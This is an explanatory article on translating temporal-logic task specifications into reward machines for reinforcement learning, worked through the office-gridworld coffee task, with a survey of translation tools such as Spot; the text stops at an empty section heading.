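# Compiling temporal-logic formulas into reward machines and using their structure in reinforcement learning

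## What are temporal-logic tasks and reward machines?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns which actions earn the most reward. Someone has to write the function that produces these rewards. It usually considers only what has just happened, but many useful tasks depend on earlier events. For example, a delivery counts only if the robot picked something up first. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order of events, and it can express such a task in one line. A reward machine is a finite automaton (a machine with a finite set of internal states) that tracks the events of a task and outputs the reward at each step. Existing software can translate many temporal-logic formulas into reward machines. An agent with access to the reward machine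 itself, not just the rewards it outputs, can often learn the task from fewer trials.

### A task that depends on the past

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with the office gridworld, which is the usual example. An agent moves north, south, east or west through a building made of square cells. It picks up coffee on a coffee cell and mail on the mail cell, and delivers what it carries by reaching the office. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Four other cells are marked A, B, C and D. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration.

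Suppose the state is only the cell where the agent stands. A reward of 1 for entering the office then sends the agent straight there without coffee. Adding a reward for the coffee cell does not help, since the agent can collect the two rewards in either order. No other choice of numbers works either. Two walks can end with the same move from the corridor into the office, even though only the first passed a coffee cell. The reward should be 1 after the first walk and 0 after the second, but a function of the old cell, the move and the new cell returns the same number for both. A reward that depends on the history in this way is non-Markovian. The ban on broken decorations is partly easier. Penalizing the agent for stepping on a decoration requires no memory, but withholding the delivery reward because it broke one earlier does, unless the episode ends at the breakage.

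Whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on what the state records. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) describe a reward for bringing someone coffee only if they asked for it earlier and have not yet had it. This reward is non-Markovian if the state holds only current requests and deliveries. In the office gridworld, adding one bit to the state, "has coffee", makes the delivery reward Markovian. A programmer can add one bit by hand, but for longer tasks, as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), finding a good way to extend the state takes considerable cleverness, especially if the extended state space has to stay small. Temporal logic and automata can be used to automate that step.

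### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for that step. Neither function depends on earlier states or actions, which is what "Markov" means here. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1.

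A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, at the start, and the same reward on the twentieth step is worth about 0.14. In a delivery task, discounting makes a short route better than a long one, whereas with γ = 1 a slow delivery would be worth as much as a quick one.

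Q-learning is the algorithm on which most of the work on reward machines builds. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step from s to s′ it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the reward is 0, the best estimate available in s′ is 0.8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 0.72, and the estimate rises to 0.46. When s′ is terminal, the target is the reward alone. These updates spread value backwards from the office, one cell at a time, along the routes the agent tries.

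The Q-learning update does not depend on the policy that chose action a. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of optimal behaviour from steps generated by another policy, even a random one. This property is important later because it lets an agent use one step to learn about several stages of a task. Tabular Q-learning, which stores one number per state and action, converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps visiting every state–action pair. When the state space is too large for a table, deep Q-networks (DQN) use a neural network instead and train it on past steps drawn from a buffer. DQN is still off-policy but loses the convergence guarantee.

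### Propositions and the labelling function

A temporal-logic formula is written over a set P of propositions, each of which is true or false at every step. In the office gridworld, c means "at a coffee cell", m means "at the mail cell", o means "at the office" and d means "on a decoration". The labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes one environment step and returns the set of propositions that are true after it. A move onto a coffee cell gives {c}, and a move onto an empty cell gives the empty set. Because c is true only while the agent stands on a coffee cell, the automaton has to record that the agent picked up coffee earlier.

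In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues let the label depend on the whole step, where an earlier definition used only the new state. Labels can then refer to changes of state, such as a movement. The programmer has to choose the vocabulary and, where necessary, build the labelling function. Building it is trivial in a gridworld, but with camera images it requires solving a recognition problem, and the theory mostly assumes this has been done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), Yu, Ye and Zhuo make this criticism of methods that infer reward machines from experience, which tend to assume noise-free detectors that are hard to get in practice.

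### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends propositional logic (¬ "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "implies") with operators that refer to later steps. An LTL formula is true or false at a given position in an infinite sequence of labels.

| Operator | Meaning | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | X o: the agent is at the office one step from now |
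| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬o U c: the agent reaches coffee, and stays out of the office until then |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | F m: the agent reaches the mail cell at some point |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬d: the agent never steps on a decoration |

Next and until are enough to define the other two operators. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is short for ¬F ¬φ. The formula φ U ψ is stronger than the English "until" because it requires ψ to happen. For example, an agent that wanders forever without entering the office (o) or finding coffee (c) violates ¬o U c.

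Nesting operators specifies the order of events. F(c ∧ F o) requires a visit to coffee and, at that point or later, a visit to the office. Camacho and colleagues write the Minecraft-style task "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" as F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory). This formula also accepts two separate trips to the factory, one after each material, but the later trip comes after both materials, so the task is still completed.

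For an agent that has to be paid at some definite moment, it matters whether a finite stretch of behaviour can settle the truth of a formula. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can make it false. F(c ∧ F o) is co-safe, and the prefix ends at the delivery. A formula is safe if every sequence that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can make it true. G ¬d is safe, and the prefix ends at the first broken decoration. The obvious formula for the whole office task, F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d, is neither. After a clean delivery the agent might still break something next week, and an agent that breaks nothing and delivers nothing never reaches a point at which delivery has become impossible. To get a co-safe formula, the author of the task has to limit the ban to the time before delivery:

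¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U (o ∧ ¬d)))

Another option is LTLf, which interprets formulas over finite sequences and so suits tasks that come in episodes. It has essentially the same syntax as LTL, but its sequences have a last step, where X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) therefore includes a second operator, weak next, which requires φ at the next step only if there is one. Some familiar formulas also change meaning, so an LTL specification reused unchanged in LTLf may describe a different task. Over infinite sequences, for example, G F A means that the agent visits cell A infinitely often. Over a finite sequence, it means only that the agent is at A on the last step, because F A must hold there too and no later step remains.

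LTLf cannot express every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) can, because its formulas can contain regular expressions. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives the example of a physician who should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), uploading the records to a server (c) from time to time and always at the end. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end, where the semicolon means "followed by" and the star means "any number of times". The paper's LTLf version needs five separate conditions and assumes that a, b and c are never true together.

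### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple ⟨Q, Σ, q₀, δ, F⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is an input alphabet, q₀ is the initial state, δ is a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and input, and F is the set of accepting states. Here each input symbol is a label, which is a set of true propositions. The automaton accepts a finite sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) has a transition relation instead of a function, so a state and input may lead to several next states or to none. It accepts a sequence if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state. NFAs matter here mainly as an intermediate step in translating formulas.

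Camacho, Chen and colleagues give a small example in which an assistive robot earns a reward if its patient takes medication, but not before lunch. The DFA has three states: no lunch yet, lunch but no medication, and both, which is the accepting state. Lunch leads from the first state to the second, medication leads from the second to the third, and lunch and medication in the same step lead directly from the first to the third. Medication before lunch has no arrow in their drawing, so a sequence that contains it can never be accepted. The state does not depend on anything else that happened that day, such as how long lunch took or what else the patient did in the morning.

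### The reward machine

A DFA gives one verdict on a whole sequence, and a learning agent needs a number after every step. A reward machine (RM) supplies it. In the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues it is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U. (The letters U and F name sets here and have nothing to do with "until" and "eventually"; the literature uses them for both.)
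- δᵤ(u, σ) is the transition function. It takes the current machine state u and the label σ and gives the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function.

There are two kinds of reward machine, which differ in δᵣ. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number that depends on the machine state and the label. In the general kind, δᵣ(u) is a reward function of the environment step (s, a, s′). This is useful when the reward should depend on something the labels omit, such as the force of a motor command. Every simple machine is also a general one, because δᵣ(u) can be the function that finds a step's label and returns the simple machine's reward for it. Most examples in the literature are simple reward machines.

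The simple machine for the office task has two ordinary states.

| Machine state | Label after the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither c nor d | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | c without d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | d | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither o nor d | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | o without d | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | d | terminal | 0 |

The machine rewards the two earlier walks differently. On the walk without coffee, the machine is still in u₀ when the agent enters the office, the label {o} contains neither c nor d, and the reward is 0. On the other walk, the machine moved to u₁ at the coffee cell, so the same step into the office brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Machine states thus correspond to stages of the task, and a person can see from the diagram what remains to be done at each stage.

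A reward machine does not need terminal states. For example, the task of patrolling A, B, C and D in that order has a machine with four states in a ring, which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent completes the round and never terminates. A general reward machine with a single state can represent ordinary Markovian rewards. However, no reward machine can distinguish histories by a property that no regular expression captures, such as an unbounded count of visits.

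Definitions of reward machines vary between papers. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the idea, defines machines without terminal states, and a broken decoration leads to an ordinary state from which the agent can earn nothing more. It puts reward functions on the transitions, as does *LTL and Beyond*. In automata theory, a machine with outputs on its transitions is a Mealy machine and one with outputs on its states is a Moore machine, so the later general definition is of the Moore type and simple machines are of the Mealy type. The penalty for failure also varies. In the table above, an agent that breaks a decoration loses only the reward it could still have earned. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a set of university course slides, uses a "task completion"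 machine that gives a positive reward for reaching an accepting terminal state and, for instance, minus infinity for reaching a rejecting one.

### The product MDP

The agent's reward now depends on the machine state as well as on the environment. The remedy is to treat the pair as the state. The product MDP has states ⟨s, u⟩, the same actions and the same discount factor, and its transition probabilities are

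p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all further rewards are 0. Before that, the reward for each step of a simple machine is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

This reward is Markovian because the step (s, a, s′) determines the label, and the label and u determine both the reward and the next machine state. Earlier steps aren't needed because u already records the part of the history that affects the reward. The two walks into the office looked identical when the state was only a cell, but their final steps now start from different states, ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ and ⟨corridor, u₁⟩.

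The policy, like the reward, must depend on the pair. In a corridor between the coffee cell and the office, the agent should move towards the coffee in u₀ and towards the office in u₁, but a policy that takes only the cell as input cannot distinguish the two cases. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) restates a general result by Brafman and colleagues that every policy on the product has an equivalent policy on full histories, and vice versa. The agent can therefore do as well using only the pair as it could using the full history.

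The agent can learn without constructing the product explicitly, by keeping track of u while it acts and running ordinary Q-learning on values q(s, u, a). Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline. It converges whenever the underlying algorithm does, but it uses the machine only as extra memory. It also has more to learn, because each pair (s, u) has its own values, and a building of 100 cells with the two-state machine above gives 200 pairs. For several formulas, De Giacomo and colleagues take the product of the environment with one DFA per formula and, after each step, add up the rewards of all formulas whose automaton is in an accepting state.

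The medication automaton stays in its accepting state once it gets there, so under that last rule the agent receives the formula's reward of 100 again at every later step. Camacho, Chen and colleagues show how to rewrite the formula so that the agent receives the reward only the first time. In the office machine, the terminal state also prevents repeated rewards.

### Where the idea came from

Bacchus and colleagues worked on planning, where the model of the environment is known, rather than learning. In their 1996 paper they attached reward values to formulas of a temporal logic of the past, with operators such as "once", "previously" and "since", because they held that a reward should depend on what has actually happened. For example, the formula "the goal holds now, and the command was given at some earlier point" rewards the response to a command. Their algorithm adds to each state a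 formula that tracks the relevant history, producing an equivalent MDP that standard methods can solve. This is the basic construction of the field, but as Brafman and colleagues point out, it did not guarantee that the extended MDP is as small as possible. In 2006 Thiébaux and colleagues proposed a logic of the future with a special symbol for receiving a reward, and built only the states that a forward search reaches.

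Work on the subject resumed about ten years later with logics over finite sequences. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) specified rewards in LDLf and compiled them into automata. Standard methods can minimise these automata, and a new reward formula requires adding only one more. Camacho, Chen and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2017, did much the same with LTLf and used off-the-shelf planners to solve the resulting MDPs. De Giacomo and colleagues applied the construction to reinforcement learning. Their agent receives only the rewards and some features that show how far each formula has progressed, not the formulas themselves.

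In a 2018 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Toro Icarte and colleagues instead let the programmer write the automaton directly, without a temporal-logic formula, and gave the automaton to the learning algorithm. They argued that a programmer has to write the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent.

A year later, Camacho and colleagues joined the two lines of work. No single specification language suits every task, and developing a separate learning algorithm for each language would duplicate a lot of work. They proposed reward machines as a common form for translating LTL and its finite and past-time variants, regular expressions, several languages from automated planning and, in principle, controlled subsets of English. They first convert a formula to a DFA, then add outputs to turn the DFA into a reward machine.

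## How is a formula turned into a reward machine?

Camacho and colleagues start from a reward specification, a set of pairs (r : φ) where r is a number and φ is a formula. After every environment step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards r whose formulas are satisfied by the labels so far. The translation has two steps, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Step 1 builds a DFA for each formula, which accepts a finite sequence of labels exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. (For a co-safe LTL formula, the DFA accepts the prefixes that already guarantee the formula is true.) Step 2 assigns a reward of r to every transition that ends in an accepting state and 0 to every other transition.

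### From formula to DFA by progression

Formula progression rewrites a formula after each label into the condition that the rest of the sequence has to meet. It needs only a few rules:

- A proposition becomes true if it is in the label and false otherwise.
- For ¬, ∧ and ∨, progress the parts and combine the results with the same connective.
- X α becomes α.
- α U β becomes β′ ∨ (α′ ∧ (α U β)), where α′ and β′ are the progressions of α and β.

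The rule for "until" splits α U β into two cases. Either β holds now, or α holds now and α U β has to hold from the next step on. The states of the DFA are the formulas that progression can reach from the original one, and its transitions are the rewriting steps.

The coffee task makes a good example:

φ = ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X ψ), where ψ = ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d)

Here ψ is the second half of the task, reaching the office without stepping on a decoration. The X operator requires the office visit to come at least one step after the coffee. The co-safe formula in the previous section had no X, but this makes no difference if no cell in the building is both a coffee cell and the office.

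Suppose the first label is {c}. The part after the "until", c ∧ ¬d ∧ X ψ, progresses to true ∧ true ∧ ψ, which is ψ. The part before it, ¬d, progresses to true, so the second case of the rule leaves φ. The result is ψ ∨ φ, which means the agent can either take this coffee to the office or ignore it and start again with another coffee later. Any sequence that satisfies φ avoids decorations up to some coffee cell and from there to the office, so it also satisfies ψ. Therefore ψ ∨ φ is equivalent to ψ.

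In the remaining cases from φ, a label with neither c nor d leaves φ unchanged, and a label with d turns it into false. From ψ, the label {o} gives true, a label with d gives false, and a label with neither o nor d leaves ψ unchanged. No label changes true or false. The DFA therefore has four states (φ, ψ, true and false), and only true is accepting. Adding a reward of 1 to the transition from ψ to true gives the office machine of the previous section, where φ was u₀, ψ was u₁, and true and false were terminal. McIlraith (2021) draws the same four-state machine in *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*.

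LTLf needs one addition to these rules because the sequence may end after any label. In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attach to each transition a bit that is 1 if the sequence would satisfy the formula by ending there. After a label without d, G ¬d stays the same and the bit is 1. F o also stays the same after an empty label, but the bit is 0. Their automata so have accepting transitions instead of accepting states, which suits a reward machine that gives rewards on transitions.

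The bit also depends on the choice of "next" operator. Strong next sets it to 0, because another step has to follow, and weak next sets it to 1. Duret-Lutz and colleagues write X for weak next and X! for strong next, whereas X in the previous section meant strong next. If someone copies φ into a tool where X means weak next, a sequence that ends on the coffee cell satisfies the formula, so the resulting machine rewards the agent when it fetches the coffee, before any delivery.

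### Merging equivalent formulas

A program that compared formulas only as strings would never finish compiling the coffee example. If the agent steps on a second coffee cell, ψ ∨ φ becomes ψ ∨ (ψ ∨ φ), and each further coffee cell adds another ψ. Each of these strings would count as a new state, although they all describe the same remaining task. To finish, the program has to treat at least some equivalent formulas as the same state.

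Testing full logical equivalence after every step takes a lot of computation, so Duret-Lutz and colleagues use a faster test called propositional equivalence. It replaces each outermost temporal subformula with a Boolean variable and compares the results. With x for ψ and y for φ, the two formulas above become x ∨ y and x ∨ (x ∨ y), which are equivalent. The number of states is always finite under this test, because every state is a Boolean combination of subformulas of the original formula, and only finitely many such combinations exist up to propositional equivalence.

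The propositional test treats ψ and φ as unrelated variables, so it does not detect that ψ ∨ φ is equivalent to ψ. This adds no states in the coffee task, because progression from φ never produces ψ on its own. The program still ends up with four states, one of which has the longer name ψ ∨ φ. The formula G F o, which over finite sequences means that the agent is at the office on the last step, does produce a duplicate. Progressing it through the label {o} gives G F o, and progressing it through the empty label gives F o ∧ G F o. These are equivalent because G F o implies F o, but the test again misses this and keeps both. Duret-Lutz and colleagues remove this kind of duplicate by rewriting (G β) ∧ β as G β during the construction and afterwards merging any two states whose outgoing transitions are identical.

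General minimisation goes further and merges any two states that accept exactly the same continuations. In a building of 100 cells, each duplicate state left unmerged adds as many as 100 states to the product MDP, and the agent has to learn the same behaviour twice.

### The route through an NFA

Alechina and Logan describe a different route as the usual one for LTLf. It translates the formula into an NFA first and then makes the NFA deterministic.

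In an NFA, a disjunction can become a choice between next states. For the coffee task, three NFA states are enough: φ, ψ and true, which is the only accepting state. From φ, the label {c} leads back to φ (ignoring this coffee) or to ψ (using it). From ψ, the label {o} leads to true or back to ψ. Neither φ nor ψ has a transition for a label containing d.

The subset construction turns this into a DFA by keeping track of every state that the NFA could be in. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states. To find the next set, the program collects all the successors of all the members. A set is accepting if at least one of its members is. Starting from {φ}, the construction reaches five sets:

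- {φ}, before the first coffee
- {φ, ψ}, after coffee
- {φ, ψ, true}, after the delivery
- {true}, after the delivery and then a broken decoration
- the empty set, after a decoration broken before the delivery

The set {φ, ψ} corresponds to the disjunction ψ ∨ φ from progression, and the empty set corresponds to false. But this time one state is redundant. The sets {φ, ψ, true} and {true} both accept every continuation, so distinguishing them doesn't affect the reward.

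A standard minimisation algorithm detects this by splitting groups of states. It begins with two groups, the accepting sets and the others. The label {o} takes {φ, ψ} to an accepting set but does not take {φ} or the empty set to one, so the algorithm gives {φ, ψ} its own group. The label {c} takes {φ} to {φ, ψ} but leaves the empty set where it is, so the algorithm separates these two next. No label separates the two accepting sets, so the algorithm merges them, which gives the same four-state machine as before.

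An NFA with k states has 2ᵏ subsets of states, here eight, but the construction builds only those reachable from the initial subset. The NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula, so in the worst case the DFA is doubly exponential in the formula's size.

### Several rewards in one machine

For several pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ), Camacho and colleagues run the automata side by side. Let the DFA for φₖ have states Qₖ, initial state qₖ,₀, transition function δₖ and accepting states Fₖ. The reward machine then has

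- states U = Q₁ × … × Qₙ
- initial state u₀ = (q₁,₀, …, qₙ,₀)
- transitions δᵤ((q₁, …, qₙ), σ) = (δ₁(q₁, σ), …, δₙ(qₙ, σ))
- rewards δᵣ((q₁, …, qₙ), σ) = the sum of rₖ over all k for which δₖ(qₖ, σ) is in Fₖ.

Camacho and colleagues prove two theorems about this construction. The first is that the machine and the specification give the same reward after every history. This holds because Step 1 built the k-th automaton to be in an accepting state exactly when the sequence of labels so far satisfies φₖ, and the machine adds rₖ in exactly those cases, as the specification requires. The second theorem bounds the machine's size. If the DFA for φₖ has mₖ states, the machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states and at most 2ⁿ different reward functions, one for each subset of the formulas.

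The bound may count combinations that never occur. Suppose the agent should get 1 for delivering coffee and 2 for delivering mail, again without stepping on decorations before the delivery. Each formula has a four-state DFA, so the bound is 16. Before anything breaks, each delivery is either not started, being carried or delivered, which gives nine combinations. Breaking a decoration makes every unfinished delivery fail at once, so one delivery can't have failed while the other can still succeed. This adds only three combinations (both failed, only coffee failed, and only mail failed), so the machine needs 12 states. Its possible rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent gets 3 if it carries coffee and mail into the office together.

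The formulas in a specification can be in different languages, because Step 2 uses only their automata. For example, a programmer could write one formula in LTLf and another as a regular expression.

### Repeated payments

The reward rule in Step 2 depends only on the state where a transition ends, so the machine also gives the reward each time it loops from an accepting state to itself. The first theorem does not rule this out, because the specification awards r after every history that satisfies φ. The machine reproduces those rewards even if whoever wrote the specification intended to give the reward only once.

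The table shows the rewards from four versions of the coffee task over seven steps with the labels {c}, ∅, {o}, ∅, {o}, {d}, ∅. In the last two rows, "final" stands for ¬X true, which holds only at the last step of a finite sequence.

| Formula, with r = 1 | Rewards at steps 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Co-safe φ from above | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| LTLf: F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| LTLf: F(c ∧ F(o ∧ final)) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
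| LTLf: G ¬d ∧ F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G(c → G(o ↔ final)) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Once a co-safe formula is satisfied, it stays satisfied, so the machine keeps giving reward even after the agent breaks a decoration at step 6. An LTLf formula can also stay satisfied permanently, but it does not have to. The formula in the second row holds from the delivery until the first broken decoration and never again. The formula in the third row holds whenever the agent is at the office after visiting a coffee cell, so it becomes true, false and true again.

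The harm depends on the case. In the first row, if γ = 0.9 and the episode never ends, the discounted rewards from the delivery onwards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at the moment of delivery instead of 1. This doesn't change the best policy if coffee is the only task, because every return grows by the same factor, but if there is also a mail task that is rewarded only once, coffee counts ten times as much as the author intended. The third row changes behaviour even with a single task, because an agent that has fetched coffee once does best to stay at the office, or to step in and out if it can't stay. The second row may be right for an author who wants the ban on breakages to continue after the delivery.

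The simplest remedy is to end the episode at the first acceptance, as Alechina and Logan's task-completion machines do. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach. It translates an LTL formula into an automaton with the Spot library, gives a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on the rest, and includes terminal states that no transition leaves. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. The formula for this task, like the obvious office formula in the previous section, is not co-safe, so success is final only because the episode ends at the cylinder.

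A terminal state is less suitable for several pairs, because the first delivery would end the episode while other tasks were unfinished. Another option is to give a reward only on transitions from a non-accepting state to an accepting one. This gives one reward in each of the first two rows of the table, but still two in the third.

Camacho and colleagues instead put the restriction into the formula. The last row of the table is their LTLf version of the office task, and the clause G(c → G(o ↔ final)) prevents a second reward. It requires that, from the first coffee on, the agent is at the office if and only if the current step is the last. When the agent first brings coffee to the office, the visit is the last step of the history so far, so the clause holds and the machine gives the reward. One step later, the visit is no longer the last step, so the clause is false and remains false however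 the history continues.

For episodic tasks, De Giacomo and colleagues instead suggest adding a proposition, Done, which becomes true when the world reaches a final configuration. A formula that requires Done can yield reward only at the end of the episode, no matter how often the rest of the formula held earlier.

### Other source languages

Step 1 works for any language whose expressions have equivalent DFAs. Camacho and colleagues list several such languages, which differ in what they can express and how convenient they are to write.

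| Language | How the author writes a task | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and co-safe LTL | Future operators over infinite sequences | Properties that a finite prefix can refute (safe) or confirm (co-safe) |
| LTLf | Future operators over finite sequences | Star-free regular expressions |
| Past-time LTL | "Yesterday", "since", "always in the past", "sometime in the past" | Conditions on the history up to now |
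| Regular expressions | Concatenation, union and repetition | Everything a DFA can recognise |
| LDLf | Logical formulas that contain regular expressions | Everything a DFA can recognise |
| LTL with regular expressions | LTL operators combined with regular expressions | The same as LDLf, in a friendlier syntax |
| A subset of TLA+, a language for verifying concurrent systems | States, actions and next-state relations | Specifications that map into a logic such as LTLf |
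| Subsets of Golog, a language for programming agents | If-then-else, while loops and nondeterministic choices | Programs that have an equivalent DFA |

"Star-free" expressions may use complement ("anything except") but not unlimited repetition, so LTLf cannot count modulo two. For example, no LTLf formula describes the pattern for rewarding every second visit to the office. With o for a step at the office and n for any other step, the regular expression for this pattern is n\* o n\* o, repeated one or more times. The reward machine needs just two states, one for an even number of visits so far and one for an odd number.

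Camacho and colleagues also express the coffee task in past-time logic. The formula holds when the agent is at the office now, has visited a coffee cell, has never stepped on a decoration, and had not yet fetched coffee at any earlier visit to the office. The last condition serves the same purpose as the clause with "final". In Golog, the user writes a procedure instead of a condition.

For a safe formula such as G ¬d, the useful DFA accepts bad prefixes, in which the agent has already stepped on a decoration. Reaching an accepting state should therefore give a negative reward, since a positive one would encourage the agent to break decorations. This is equivalent to specifying the pair (−1 : F d). Again, the machine must not repeat the penalty at every later step.

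Some formulas have no suitable DFA. Over infinite sequences, for example, G F A requires infinitely many visits to cell A, and no finite history can confirm or refute that. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate any LTL formula into LTLf+, a language that applies LTLf formulas to the prefixes of an infinite sequence. The intermediate steps can then use DFA tools, including minimisation. The final automaton still runs on infinite sequences, so it isn't the DFA that Step 1 requires. Camacho and colleagues also name the 2006 logic of Thiébaux and colleagues as a possible exception among the logics that earlier researchers used for rewards.

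### Software for the translation

Spot is the only tool on Alechina and Logan's list with clear signs of active maintenance in 2026. It is an open-source library for LTL and for automata on infinite sequences, and *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026) describes its support for LTLf and DFAs as recent. Version 2.15 came out on 24 April and a corrected version, 2.15.1, the next day (Spot, 2026). Version 2.15 speeds up the translation of syntactic obligations, which are formulas built from safe and co-safe parts with Boolean operators. F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d is one example. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026), the paper behind this change, claims that Spot is the only tool known to its authors that guarantees minimal deterministic automata for such formulas. Because those automata read infinite sequences, the LTLf tool is the more direct choice for an episodic task.

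That tool is Spot's *ltlf2dfa*, a command-line program that uses the method of Duret-Lutz and colleagues. It can label each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, so the user can see what each stage of the task means. It either translates the whole formula directly or splits it at the outer Boolean operators and translates each part separately, which lets it minimise the parts' automata before combining them. Older software often translated LTLf into LTL, then into an automaton on infinite sequences, and finally into a DFA. Spot's release notes describe that approach as "very slow" and the new tool as much faster.

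Spot is fast partly because of how it stores transitions. With 3 propositions there are 8 possible labels, but with 20 there are more than a million, so a table with one entry per label would be impractical. Spot instead stores the transitions of each state as a decision diagram, a graph that tests one proposition at a time, skips those that make no difference and shares identical parts between states. For φ in the coffee task, the diagram tests only d and c. Spot can therefore compute all progressions of a formula together instead of label by label.

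Turning the output into a reward machine still takes a little programming. Spot has no file format specifically for DFAs, so it prints them in a format meant for automata on infinite sequences, with marks on the accepting transitions. A conversion script has to put the reward on the marked transitions and add a failure state, because the printed automaton omits all transitions to false. The script also has to handle the loop on the state true, which is marked as well. Rewarding every marked transition would reproduce the first row of the payment table.

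The other tools show less recent activity:

- WhiteMech's *LTLf2DFA* is a Python package from Sapienza University of Rome. It turns LTLf or past-time formulas into minimal DFAs with the help of MONA, an older automata program. The newest release in WhiteMech's *LTLf and PLTLf to Deterministic Finite-state Automata (DFA)* (2022), its page in the Python package index, dates from February 2022. Ecosyste.ms' *From LTLf / PPLTL to Deterministic Finite-state Automata (DFA)*, a directory entry last updated in August 2025, gives March 2024 for the latest change to the code.
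- Lydia, from the same group, splits a formula at every operator, builds small automata and combines them. A related program for synthesis, *LydiaSyft* (2024), appeared as an alpha version in November 2024.
- Lisa splits only the outermost conjunctions. As Bansal (2024), in *DAG Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions*, explains, compositional tools of this kind leave the smallest pieces to a direct translator such as Spot or MONA.
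- Owl, from the Technical University of Munich, translates LTL over infinite sequences.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Lisa or Owl in 2026. Spot is the safest choice for a new project that starts from LTLf, although LTLf2DFA is still easy to install and should be adequate for formulas as short as the ones above.

Spot can also translate most formulas much longer than these. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used it on 1,145 problems from a synthesis competition, each a conjunction of several LTLf formulas, and translated the formulas separately. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, 30 (2.6%) ran out of time while Spot was still building the automata. The problems come from automatic controller construction, not reinforcement learning, so the failure rate for reward specifications may well differ.

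## How large can the machine get?

In the worst case, the size of the DFA is doubly exponential in the formula's length, so a formula of length ℓ may need on the order of 2^(2^ℓ) states. Camacho and colleagues give this worst case for LTLf and LDLf, and for safe and co-safe LTL, where they credit a 2001 paper by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. For LTLf, *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) credits the upper bound to a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi. Formulas for real tasks rarely come near this limit, but much slower growth can still cause trouble. For example, a task made up of ten errands that the agent may run in any order needs 1,024 states.

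### Where the two exponentials come from

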